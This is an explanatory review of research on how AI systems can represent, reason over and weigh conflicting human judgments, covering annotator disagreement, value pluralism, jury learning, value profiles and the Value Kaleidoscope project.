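# Whether AI systems can represent and reason over conflicting human perspectives

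## What it means for a machine to hold several perspectives

People disagree about what is offensive, what is fair and what to do, but AI systems still have to produce an output. A moderation filter removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot gives some reply to a question about assisted dying. Developers have usually treated disagreement as error, collecting several people's judgments on each item, keeping the majority's answer and discarding the rest. Two groups of researchers reject this practice. Perspectivists, who work in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), keep each person's judgment as data. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on learning from such disagreement. Researchers on pluralistic alignment ask how a finished system's behaviour should reflect people whose values differ. *Position* (Sorensen,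 Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out this programme for language models.

Combining people's ratings into a single score can hide their disagreement. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) is a collection of Reddit threads in which people have marked what each comment implies. In one thread, on a news post about Ukrainians who joined the Pride parade in Warsaw while their own country was at war, a user asks why they think it acceptable to protest in "a country that isnt theirs". Suppose ten people rate this comment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (offensive), and five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The mean is 3, a view that none of them holds. Ten people who all found the comment mildly off-putting would also produce a 3, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the raters disagreed. A majority vote has the same problem, because an eleventh rater would decide the result and five people's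 judgment would be lost.

### Representing, reasoning and weighing

The filter could still reasonably act on a score of 3, for example by attaching a warning and leaving the comment up, but the score is wrong as a description of what the ten people think. A system can act well on people's judgments while describing them badly, or the reverse.

*Representing* perspectives means keeping them distinct and getting them right. The evidence has to come from the people represented, so researchers compare the model's version with judgments those people gave on items the model never saw in training. A fluent account of what religious conservatives think shows very little until someone has compared it with what religious conservatives say. A model can leave out views that people hold (poor coverage) or distort the views it includes (poor fidelity), and either fault can occur without the other.

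*Reasoning* over perspectives means working out where they conflict and why. Two people may both rate the comment a 5 for unrelated reasons, or rate it four points apart because they differ on one narrow matter. In their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that a model can match how often people give each answer without having recovered their reasons. Showing that a model reasons over perspectives therefore requires evidence about reasons, such as a comparison between the model's account of a conflict and the explanations of the people on each side. Evidence could also come from changing details of the case. If a model attributes one side's objection to the marchers being guests in Poland, its prediction for that side should change when the marchers are citizens, but its prediction for people who object to Pride parades as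 such should not.

*Weighing* means turning conflicting judgments into one output. Anyone can check whether a system followed its stated rule, but opinion data alone cannot settle whether that rule suits the system's purpose. Wu and Bodhwani observe that a model of public opinion should preserve the proportions in which people hold their views, while a tool for public deliberation may give neglected arguments extra space, and a fairness policy may put the worst-served group first.

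Older tools show that the three abilities can occur separately. An opinion poll represents views but has neither of the other two abilities. A machine that counts ballots applies a weighing rule without understanding what the election is about.

### How people's judgments get into a model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It produces text one word at a time using those estimates. Developers then adjust the raw model with the help of raters, people who label, score or compare texts. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which in its standard form takes a request and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. In preference training, usually called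 RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers.

Preference training combines several people's judgments into a single number. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) said that most alignment work assumes, without stating it, that there is one target for everybody. Sorensen gave the example of raters who tend to find 7 the most "random" number, so models trained on their preferences almost always pick 7 when asked for a random number. Other numbers are just as good, but the training rewards the top-scoring answer every time.

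### When a disagreement is not about values

Disagreement among raters is worth preserving as a set of perspectives only if differing perspectives caused it, and it can have many other causes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, uses "ambiguity" for instructions that leave the answer open, "impossibility" for items that contain too little information, and "subjectivity" for judgments that depend on the rater's own values, feelings or beliefs. A rater who does not know whether "offensive" covers rudeness about foreigners' politics faces ambiguity, while one who sees the Warsaw comment without the rest of the thread may face impossibility. The paper suggests the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity, which is to improve the instructions and refine the categories. A perspectivist would object, because tighter instructions can make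 raters agree simply by telling them whose standard to apply.

Disagreement over facts is different again. The Reddit user conceded that Polish citizenship would change matters, so two readers with the same values could disagree about whether the marchers had overstepped if only one of them believed the marchers were citizens. Checking the marchers' citizenship would settle that dispute, but it would not settle one between someone who thinks guests owe their hosts restraint and someone who thinks, as the next user in the thread suggested, that human rights belong to everyone.

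Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. A rater who objects to every joke about religion shows a systematic pattern, while one who answers the same item differently each time may just be tired. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it, which behavioural scientists call a non-attitude. In experiments for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering also risks removing people who aren't careless, because someone torn between two values may well answer differently on different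 days.

Schouten and colleagues re-examined 47 English comments to measure how much disagreement remains once errors and misunderstandings are removed. The three annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on which feature of a comment's meaning was considered. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that differed but were compatible, agreement rose to at least 72% on every feature. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings that the annotators accepted as valid. The sample is small and leaves out the sharpest disagreements, because it includes only comments on which the annotators already agreed about some basic questions, such as whether the comment was potentially toxic at all.

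Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters comparing chatbot answers disagreed on 39% of the answer pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In samples of these disagreements that they examined by hand, answer length played a part in 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Whether the chatbot should have complied or refused came up in only about one case in twenty. Much of the disagreement among chatbot raters is therefore closer to taste than to ethics. A preference for short answers is real, but we can learn little from it about how a system would handle conflicting principles.

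### Value pluralism and incommensurability

Value pluralism is the view that some disagreements would remain even if everyone were informed, careful and clear. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known modern defender, explained it in "On the Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. He argued that the true answers to ethical questions do not all fit together. He was opposing a belief he had found in thinkers from Plato to the Enlightenment, that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. One person thinks we must always tell the truth, while another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive to tell. Rigorous justice clashes with mercy, even within one person, but this does not mean that one of the values is false.

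Monists, unlike pluralists, hold that there is one ultimate value, such as happiness, and that other apparent values matter because they contribute to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), one argument against monism starts from regret. People who have made the right choice may still reasonably regret what they gave up, and it is hard to see why anyone would regret having more of a good instead of less of the same good. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reports the reply that even a single value such as pleasure can have distinct aspects, so monists can also make sense of regret. The argument does not settle the matter. Pluralists are committed to the view that some losses are unavoidable. Bernard Williams, in *Conflicts of values* (1981), took Berlin to have shown that we cannot conceive of eliminating value conflict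 without losing some value.

None of this makes all opinions equally good. Berlin illustrated relativism with two people, one who prefers coffee and one who prefers champagne, and who have nothing more to say about it. Pluralism, as he understood it, requires that people with different values can understand what the other side sees in its own. He also thought there were limits to what could count as a human value, and gave the example of someone who worships wood only because it is wood and can offer no further reason. On this view, a list of recorded opinions is a starting point, and somebody still has to ask which of them express goals that other people can understand.

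The word "incommensurable" causes the most trouble when engineers draw on this philosophy. Chang distinguishes six ideas that philosophers have attached to it. On her reading, Berlin used it for values that people cannot fully realise together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* attributes to him the further claim that values have no "common currency". Chang reserves the word for the lack of a common unit. If fairness and pleasure are incommensurable in this sense, there is no scale on which one is worth 20 units more than the other, or three times as much.

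Two things without a common unit may still be comparable. A person can rank priorities first, second and third without measuring the gaps between them. Chang adds that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Two careers might be incomparable in terms of well-being but easy to compare in terms of economic security. She also argues that two comparable options can be "on a par", a fourth relation in which neither is better and they are not equally good.

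### Rules for weighing

Four weighing rules recur in the systems that researchers have built or proposed.

- The *majority* rule picks the option that most people choose.
- The *mean* rule picks the option with the highest average score.
- Under a *Borda count* each person ranks the options, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins.
- The *max-min* rule picks the option whose worst-off party does best.

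They demand different things of the data. Majority and Borda need only each person's choice or ranking. The mean needs a common unit, so that one person's step from 1 to 2 counts for as much as another's step from 4 to 5. Max-min needs to know who is worst off, and so it needs one person's 2 to be comparable with another person's 2. Sorensen and colleagues show that the mean and max-min are the two ends of one family of rules. If $n$ people give an option the scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the option's overall value is

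$$W = \left(\frac{s_1^{p} + s_2^{p} + \dots + s_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $p$ is at most 1. At $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ decreases, low scores pull the result down more, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$, only the lowest score counts. (At $p = 0$, $1/p$ is undefined, so the $n$th root of the product of the scores replaces the formula.) The choice of $p$ is a moral decision about how much inequality to tolerate, and the scores don't determine it.

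Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes commensurability. They add that trading off objectives, like most of machine learning, is incompatible with many pluralists' view that values are incommensurable and cannot be traded off. By Chang's distinctions, they concede too much. The lack of a common unit rules out a weighted sum with fixed weights, but not rankings or case-by-case judgments. Berlin recommended trade-offs, with priorities that were "never final and absolute", and thought the first public duty was to avoid extremes of suffering. A pluralist of this kind cannot accept a single rate of exchange between liberty and equality for every case.

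### Three kinds of pluralism

People who call a model pluralistic may mean any of three things, which Sorensen and colleagues defined. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

A model with *Overton pluralism* sets out all three positions in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window as every reasonable answer, meaning one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant part of the population would agree with. A reply is judged on coverage, the share of these answers it includes. Wu and Bodhwani also measure validity, the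 share of the views in the reply that people actually support, since a model could otherwise score well by listing every position imaginable. Somebody has to decide how wide the window is, and if they draw it badly, the reply can create false balance by presenting a weak claim as equal to a strong one.

*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to take up a stated perspective faithfully. For example, if the user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it argues consistently from that priority. A change in the model's answer doesn't prove this ability, because a model given the label "elderly resident" may fall back on a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani measure how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, with and without the label, to see whether the label brings them closer. Sorensen and colleagues add that developers must choose which perspectives a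 model may adopt, and that broad labels obscure differences among the people they describe.

A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the population does. Over a hundred runs, it would recommend broad expansion about fifty times, exemptions about thirty times and the present arrangement about twenty times. This is useful for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey before paying for it. It is odd in an adviser, because each user receives one view and no hint of the others. Harmful opinions also appear in proportion to their popularity. And a model can match the population closely overall, with its shares off by only a tenth, yet never give an answer that one person in ten holds.

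A single system need not do all of this, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one always could. A reply that lists every position differs from the reply that half the city would give. All three are forms of representation, so a model could pass all three tests without identifying why the positions conflict, and the city would still have to decide what to do about its streets.

### Whose judgments define success

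The split of 50, 30 and 20 has to come from some actual group of people. For a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, Sorensen and colleagues could not say which group that should be. Wu and Bodhwani's second question for anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic is whose judgments define success. Those people are the reference population, and their actual judgments decide whether a representation is correct. The reference population may be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over sixty. One survey can supply all of these, but they are different targets, and a model can be right about a city's residents on average while being wrong about every group within it. Dividing people into finer groups also makes the estimates of what each group thinks less certain, because each group contains fewer respondents.

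Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature available up to October 14, 2026 by kind of pluralism and by human reference population. Of the 70 works in their corpus, 29 specified both clearly enough to classify. Some tested more than one combination, which gave 38 classified results, with 4 for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. Of the same 38 results, 7 concerned an aggregate population, 17 a country or region and 14 a subgroup. These counts cover only the papers that Wu and Bodhwani found and coded under their own criteria, not the whole field, and they do not show that one kind of pluralism works better than another. All four Overton results used an aggregate population, so none of the classified papers tested whether a model's answer covers the views of a particular country or subgroup.

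This scheme does not cover single individuals. Wu and Bodhwani treat predicting one person's preferences as a related but separate problem because, they argue, success with one user shows nothing about how a model represents disagreement across a population. Many perspectivist models still start from the individual and make a separate prediction for each rater.

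## Jury learning: predicting how each rater would judge

Perspectivists object that training a moderation filter on the majority's label silences the minority. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, added that majority labels make the training data worse. Different raters usually label different comments. Suppose the same phrase appears in two comments, and most raters of the first find it offensive while most raters of the second do not. The model is then trained on contradictory labels for the phrase, even if every rater was consistent.

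A majority vote can also discard expertise. Davani and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs in which raters from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on the crowdwork sites where developers recruit raters, so they would usually be outvoted.

### One prediction per rater

Davani and colleagues moved the vote to the end of the process. They attached a separate output layer for each rater to BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Each layer learns only from its own rater's labels, but all the labels adjust the shared part of the network, so predictions for a rater who labelled few posts still benefit from everyone else's labels. When the filter must give a single answer, it uses the majority of the predicted labels.

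The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. Models were compared by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. The new network scored 59.5 at predicting the majority's label, against 57.3 for a model trained directly on that label. Eighteen separate models, one per rater, scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train one. The spread among the network's predicted labels also tracked the raters' actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, so a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

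The gain in accuracy did not hold on every dataset. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 people, the new network beat the ordinary model on only two emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the new network did better on four, but the two models' scores still largely overlapped. The more dependable benefit is that training preserves individual judgments, so someone can decide afterwards how to combine them.

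### How a jury reaches a verdict

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs the filter make that decision. Its data came from 17,280 people who had rated social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, these raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Most had rated only 20 comments, which is very little to learn from, so Gordon and colleagues borrowed from recommender systems, which predict how much a Netflix subscriber will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Unlike a film, which usually has some ratings already, a new comment has none, so their system also has to predict from the text.

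It works in four steps.

1. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers. The system has also learned such a list for each rater and for each group that raters belong to, such as women or conservatives. A network combines all of these to predict the score that a particular rater would give. Because each rater has a separate list, the prediction can depart from what is typical of the rater's groups.
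2. The user fills the seats of a jury, normally twelve, by naming characteristics or particular raters.
3. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts each one's score for the comment and averages the scores.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the main experiments, and reports the median of the averages. The user also sees how the other juries would have decided.

Take the comment about Ukrainians at the Warsaw Pride parade. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predicted scores average 1.7 among raters over 60 and 0.6 among raters under 35. If a moderator gives three seats to the older group and nine to the younger, a typical jury's average is

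$$\frac{3 \times 1.7 + 9 \times 0.6}{12} \approx 0.88$$

This is below the threshold of 1, so the comment stays up. With five older and seven younger jurors, the average is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.7 + 7 \times 0.6}{12} \approx 1.06$$

and the filter removes it. The predictions for individual raters are the same in both cases. Only the seats have changed. Raters within each age group also differ, so some of the 100 juries with five older members would fall below 1, and the moderator would see that the verdict was close.

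Moving one seat instead of two would give an average of 0.97 and leave the comment up. Gordon and colleagues included a tool that finds the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. A user can also vary the jury's makeup by comment, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

### Accuracy and changed decisions

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. The predicted score for an individual rater was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The standard classifier's average error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62). An error of 0.61 is still large, because a score of 1 is enough for a comment to count as toxic. Errors about different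 people partly cancel out when averaged, so the predicted average for panels of ten real raters was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 people who moderate online communities, mostly on Discord, to each design a jury, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Raters tended to disagree more about the comments whose verdict changed, with pairs of raters disagreeing 46.4% of the time about those comments and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

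The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing jurors. The comparison changed the prediction model as well as the panel's make-up, and a more accurate model would have reversed some decisions with any jury. The figure also does not show that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues claim only that the procedure makes an existing choice explicit, and they warn that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The simulated jurors also never deliberate. The system represents individual judgments and weighs them by an explicit rule, but it does not model why the jurors disagree.

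### From juries to rating histories

Later work still predicts individual raters' judgments, but mostly with different methods. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how specific raters had labelled new items. The winning team further trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets in which raters often disagreed, then put as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible into the prompt.

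How well this worked depended heavily on the data. On short exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people had labelled as ironic or not, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. In another task, four people had each rated the same 500 pairs of questions for similarity of meaning and explained their ratings. The best system was off by 8% of the scale's length, compared with 36% for the most common label. The small number of raters and their explanations may both have helped, but the effect of each can't be determined from these results.

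A compromise is to predict judgments for clusters of people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tended to agree. Its models of these clusters beat both a model of the majority label and models of individual raters, and they took less computation than one model per person.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets. The methods made larger errors on raters whose ratings differed more often from other people's ratings of the same text. This is a problem for perspectivism, which aims to preserve the judgments that a majority vote discards. Some of these raters may have been careless, and no method can predict random answers, but sincere disagreement would produce the same pattern. Raters who had given few ratings were not significantly harder to predict. This seems at odds with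 the trouble Davani and colleagues had with such raters, though there could still be an effect in particular datasets. Lowmanstone and colleagues left out prompted language models because they had cost too much in early trials and performed no better.

### Does reasoning first help?

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering might make a language model consider how different people would see an item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea without giving the model any information about individual raters. The model received a text and the instructions given to the raters, and had to estimate what share of the raters would say yes.

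Ni and colleagues compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models when told to reason first, and models already trained to reason at length on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding. They used five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with and without example items in the prompt. They obtained the estimate either by asking for a percentage or by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. They ran the resulting 60 setups on five datasets covering hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. Asking for a percentage gave much better estimates, so the main results use that method.

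They used two measures. If a share $p$ of the raters says yes, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when they split evenly. *Variance correlation* is the correlation, across items, between the raters' variance and the variance implied by the model's estimate $\hat{p}$. A high value means that the model can identify which items people dispute. It does not show whether the model predicts the correct majority, because shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance. *Distribution distance*, the average of $|p - \hat{p}|$, does detect this error. If the model estimates 80% when the true share is 20%, the distance is 0.6.

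Ni and colleagues tested models on the most disputed items, where at least a third of the raters took the minority side. On these items, reasoning-trained models, trained on problems with one right answer, had the smaller distance in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons with ordinary chat models. In 70% of comparisons, chat models did better when told to reason first than when they answered immediately. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning-trained models did better in 62% of comparisons on distance and 40% on variance correlation, though the 40% figure was not statistically significant. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped.

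The reasoning-trained models' disadvantage was consistent but not drastic. On the disputed items, with no examples in the prompt, their average estimates were 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points further off than those of chat models that reasoned first, depending on the dataset.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart V3 had given different estimates, to find out why. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single answer encourages R1's assumption. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by changing the training. Reasoning of either kind was a poor substitute for data about people, since small models trained on thousands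 of real ratings did better than the best large model on eight of the ten test sets.

DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from 2025, two from the DeepSeek-R1 series and five somewhat newer. For each test item, 100 people had given their judgments, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. Reasoning brought the models' spread of answers closer to people's in 19 of 21 cases. This does not contradict Ni and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after reasoning, not the answers of models trained differently.

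Chen and colleagues then inserted one model's reasoning into another. The inserted text accounted for about 99% of the variation in how often the top answer was correct. The model that received the text accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in how well the full distribution of answers matched people's. The reasoning thus determined which answer came first but had much less effect on the proportions of the rest. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is mainly a question of meaning, so the result may not carry over to disputes about values. Neither study covers the models of 2026, so their findings don't establish limits on what those models can do.

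*Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes extracting the arguments for each possible answer from a model's reasoning text, including arguments for answers the model rejects. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) reports preliminary results from comparing the reasoning and conclusions of several AI agents on the same case. People disagreed much less about cases where the agents reached the same conclusion by different reasoning (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than about cases where both the reasoning and the conclusions differed (0.75).

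### What group membership predicts

A jury's seats usually go to groups, and a long-standing objection is that group membership predicts little about an individual. Inferring a person's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Gordon and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When their model was given raters' groups but not their identities, its average error fell by 0.09, to 0.81. Adding the identities brought the total reduction to 0.29. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added layers for demographic groups to the kind of network that Davani and colleagues had built, and found no significant improvement in predicting who would call a comment toxic.

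Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3, an open language model, on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people in the United States. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number for the rater, or both.

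For raters who had appeared in training, demographic details improved predictions somewhat, and the rater's identifying number improved them far more. For new raters, neither gave any real advantage over the text alone. An identifying number that wasn't in the training data cannot help, but age, gender, race and education should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to people's judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement from demographic details was concentrated among raters whose combination of details was unique in the test data, and was small for raters who shared a common combination. The model was therefore using the details to identify individual raters.

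The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which raters' demographics improved predictions and their ID numbers made them worse. In the 2025 competition, one team's smaller model predicted better when given raters' nationality and ethnicity, but the winning team found that demographics added almost nothing once the prompt contained a rater's past labels.

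This objection is weaker against jury learning than against systems that rely on a group label alone. Jury learning uses groups to choose jurors, then predicts the ratings of particular people who have their own records. A community may want women on the jury for posts about women because they have a stake in the outcome, whether or not gender predicts their ratings. But a moderator who adds women in the hope of stricter verdicts may see little change. Jurors must also come from the people who have already rated comments for the dataset, and they may have little in common with the community's members.

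The objection is stronger against the simpler practice of describing a person in a prompt and asking the model to answer as that person. In a preliminary experiment for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 825 utterances under personas based on two real experts and again with no persona. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical labels and 0 for chance-level agreement. The labels depended more on the model than on the persona. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 when one model used different personas, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models used the same persona.

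### Value profiles

One reply is to describe each person by what their judgments have in common. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a rater's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A different model then predicted the rater's other ratings from this description. They tested the method on raters who were not used in training, so it can handle a new person who supplies a few ratings.

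To compare descriptions, they measured how much each one reduced the error of the predictions. If $L_0$ is the error with no information about the rater, $L_V$ the error with the value profile and $L_E$ the error with the past ratings themselves, the profile preserves

$$\frac{L_0 - L_V}{L_0 - L_E}$$

of the usable information. On all four of the large datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. Past ratings predicted best, profiles came next, and demographics usually added little. The exception was a political opinion survey, where party and ideology matter a great deal.

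The profiles also revealed groups that demographic categories miss. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, sorting raters into just two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information, more than sorting them by country did. The profiles differed mainly in how sensitive raters were to toxic language in general. When the researchers used four profiles, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. On the political survey, by contrast, the profiles largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the model had not been given anyone's ideology.

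Users can read and edit the profile on which a prediction is based. On whether refusing a vaccine is moral, a profile that stressed individual liberty led to a 92% probability of "moral", while one that put the collective good first led to a 94% probability of "immoral". When the researchers gave Gemini, Google's language model, pairs of profiles and pairs of predictions like these, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. This shows that the predictions follow the wording of the profiles, but not that the profiles describe people accurately.

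Sorensen and colleagues also used 100 profiles as a simulated jury to predict how likely two raters were to agree about a new item. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement. This may be partly because agreement was measured from about five raters per item, but such a jury cannot yet precisely identify disputed items.

A profile is still a guess about a rater's reasons, based only on their ratings. Someone who never marks crude jokes as offensive may care about free speech or may find the jokes funny, and the ratings alone cannot show which. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) instead uses explanations the raters wrote themselves, and builds models that produce both a label and a reason for each rater. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their own profiles, but had not yet asked any raters whether the profiles represented them well.

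## Value Kaleidoscope and the moral graph: representing values instead of opinions

Two projects try to record the values behind people's opinions more directly than value profiles do. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had a language model list the considerations that bear on a situation and asked people to check the lists. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview people about what matters to them. For example, two friends of a bad novelist may disagree about whether to praise his book even though both care about honesty and about him, and a survey of their opinions would record only the disagreement.

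### Values that GPT-4 proposed

Sorensen and colleagues filtered 1.3 million situations that members of the public had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that gives moral verdicts, down to 31,000. For each one, they prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to list the values, rights and duties that someone might consider. They defined a value as a good or ideal that people pursue, a right as a claim against others, and a duty as an obligation to others or to society. GPT-4 also explained each item and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries and cost about $1,000 to generate. Other researchers have since used it to train models to give broader answers.

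Sorensen and colleagues then used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a small open model that suggests considerations for a situation, estimates how likely each is to be relevant and whether it supports or opposes the action, and writes a short explanation. To make a list, the full system generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores, and removes near-duplicates, which usually leaves about eight.

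One of their examples is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty is relevant and opposes the lie. The friend's well-being is relevant and supports it. Economic well-being is not relevant. This represents the dilemma without resolving it, but Sorensen and colleagues also tested a simple weighing rule for cases that need a verdict. For an action $a$, they multiply each consideration's relevance $R(v|a)$ by its valence $V(v|a)$, meaning the probabilities that it supports the action, opposes it or could do either, and add up the results:

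$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v|a) \times V(v|a)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that Kaleido gives these scores for the lie:

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (value) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Friend's well-being (value) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The totals are $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ in support, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ against, and 0.27 for either. The shares are 40%, 45% and 15%, which is nearly a tie. If the list also includes a duty to tell the truth, with the same scores as honesty, the share against rises to 60% and the share in support falls to 27%, although nobody has found a new reason not to lie.

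The system can count the same consideration more than once, because it looks for duplicates only among items of the same type. Its published output for stealing candy from a baby lists respect for property as a value, a right and a duty. The rule also doesn't measure importance separately from relevance. Honesty is relevant to a white lie, but many people would say it matters little there. A user can partly correct for these problems by setting any item's weight to zero. An agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right has a similar problem deciding how much each theory should count.

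The totals may be more useful as a warning that people will disagree. Kaleido's scores were more evenly split on situations from datasets labelled ambiguous or controversial, though Sorensen and colleagues had not trained it to recognise such cases. However, the "controversial" labels came from crowdworkers' guesses about how many people would agree, not from measured disagreement.

Kaleido's scores also change with the details of a case. In the example "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the kiss. If Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes it, and if Marco is sick, health becomes relevant and also opposes it. A system that tracks reasons should respond this way, but the example does not show that Kaleido's reasons change in the same way as those of any particular group of people.

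### What people made of the lists

Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of ValuePrism. All three rated the entry good in 91% of cases, and all three accepted GPT-4's label of support, opposition or either in 87%. When asked to add anything missing, they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time.

Crowdworkers also compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 new situations. They preferred the largest Kaleido model's lists 58.3% of the time overall and 71.1% of the time for coverage. Some of this preference is probably due to the length of the lists. A smaller Kaleido model won 65.1% of the coverage comparisons when it listed about eight items, 86.1% when Sorensen and colleagues adjusted it to list about eleven, and 27.4% with five.

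A second study asked more than 600 people in the United States, recruited with an effort to include marginalised groups, whether they agreed with each of 683 entries and whether the list for a situation left out their perspective. They agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Many of those who reported one wrote only "Yes" or gave an answer that did not fit the scheme of values, rights and duties, so the 30% is a poor count of real omissions, though it is still far higher than 0.35%. Noticing that a list leaves out your own perspective is much easier than thinking of a consideration that a plausible list has missed.

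Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Some of the groups were small (34 participants were Hispanic, for example), so the study could easily have missed real differences.

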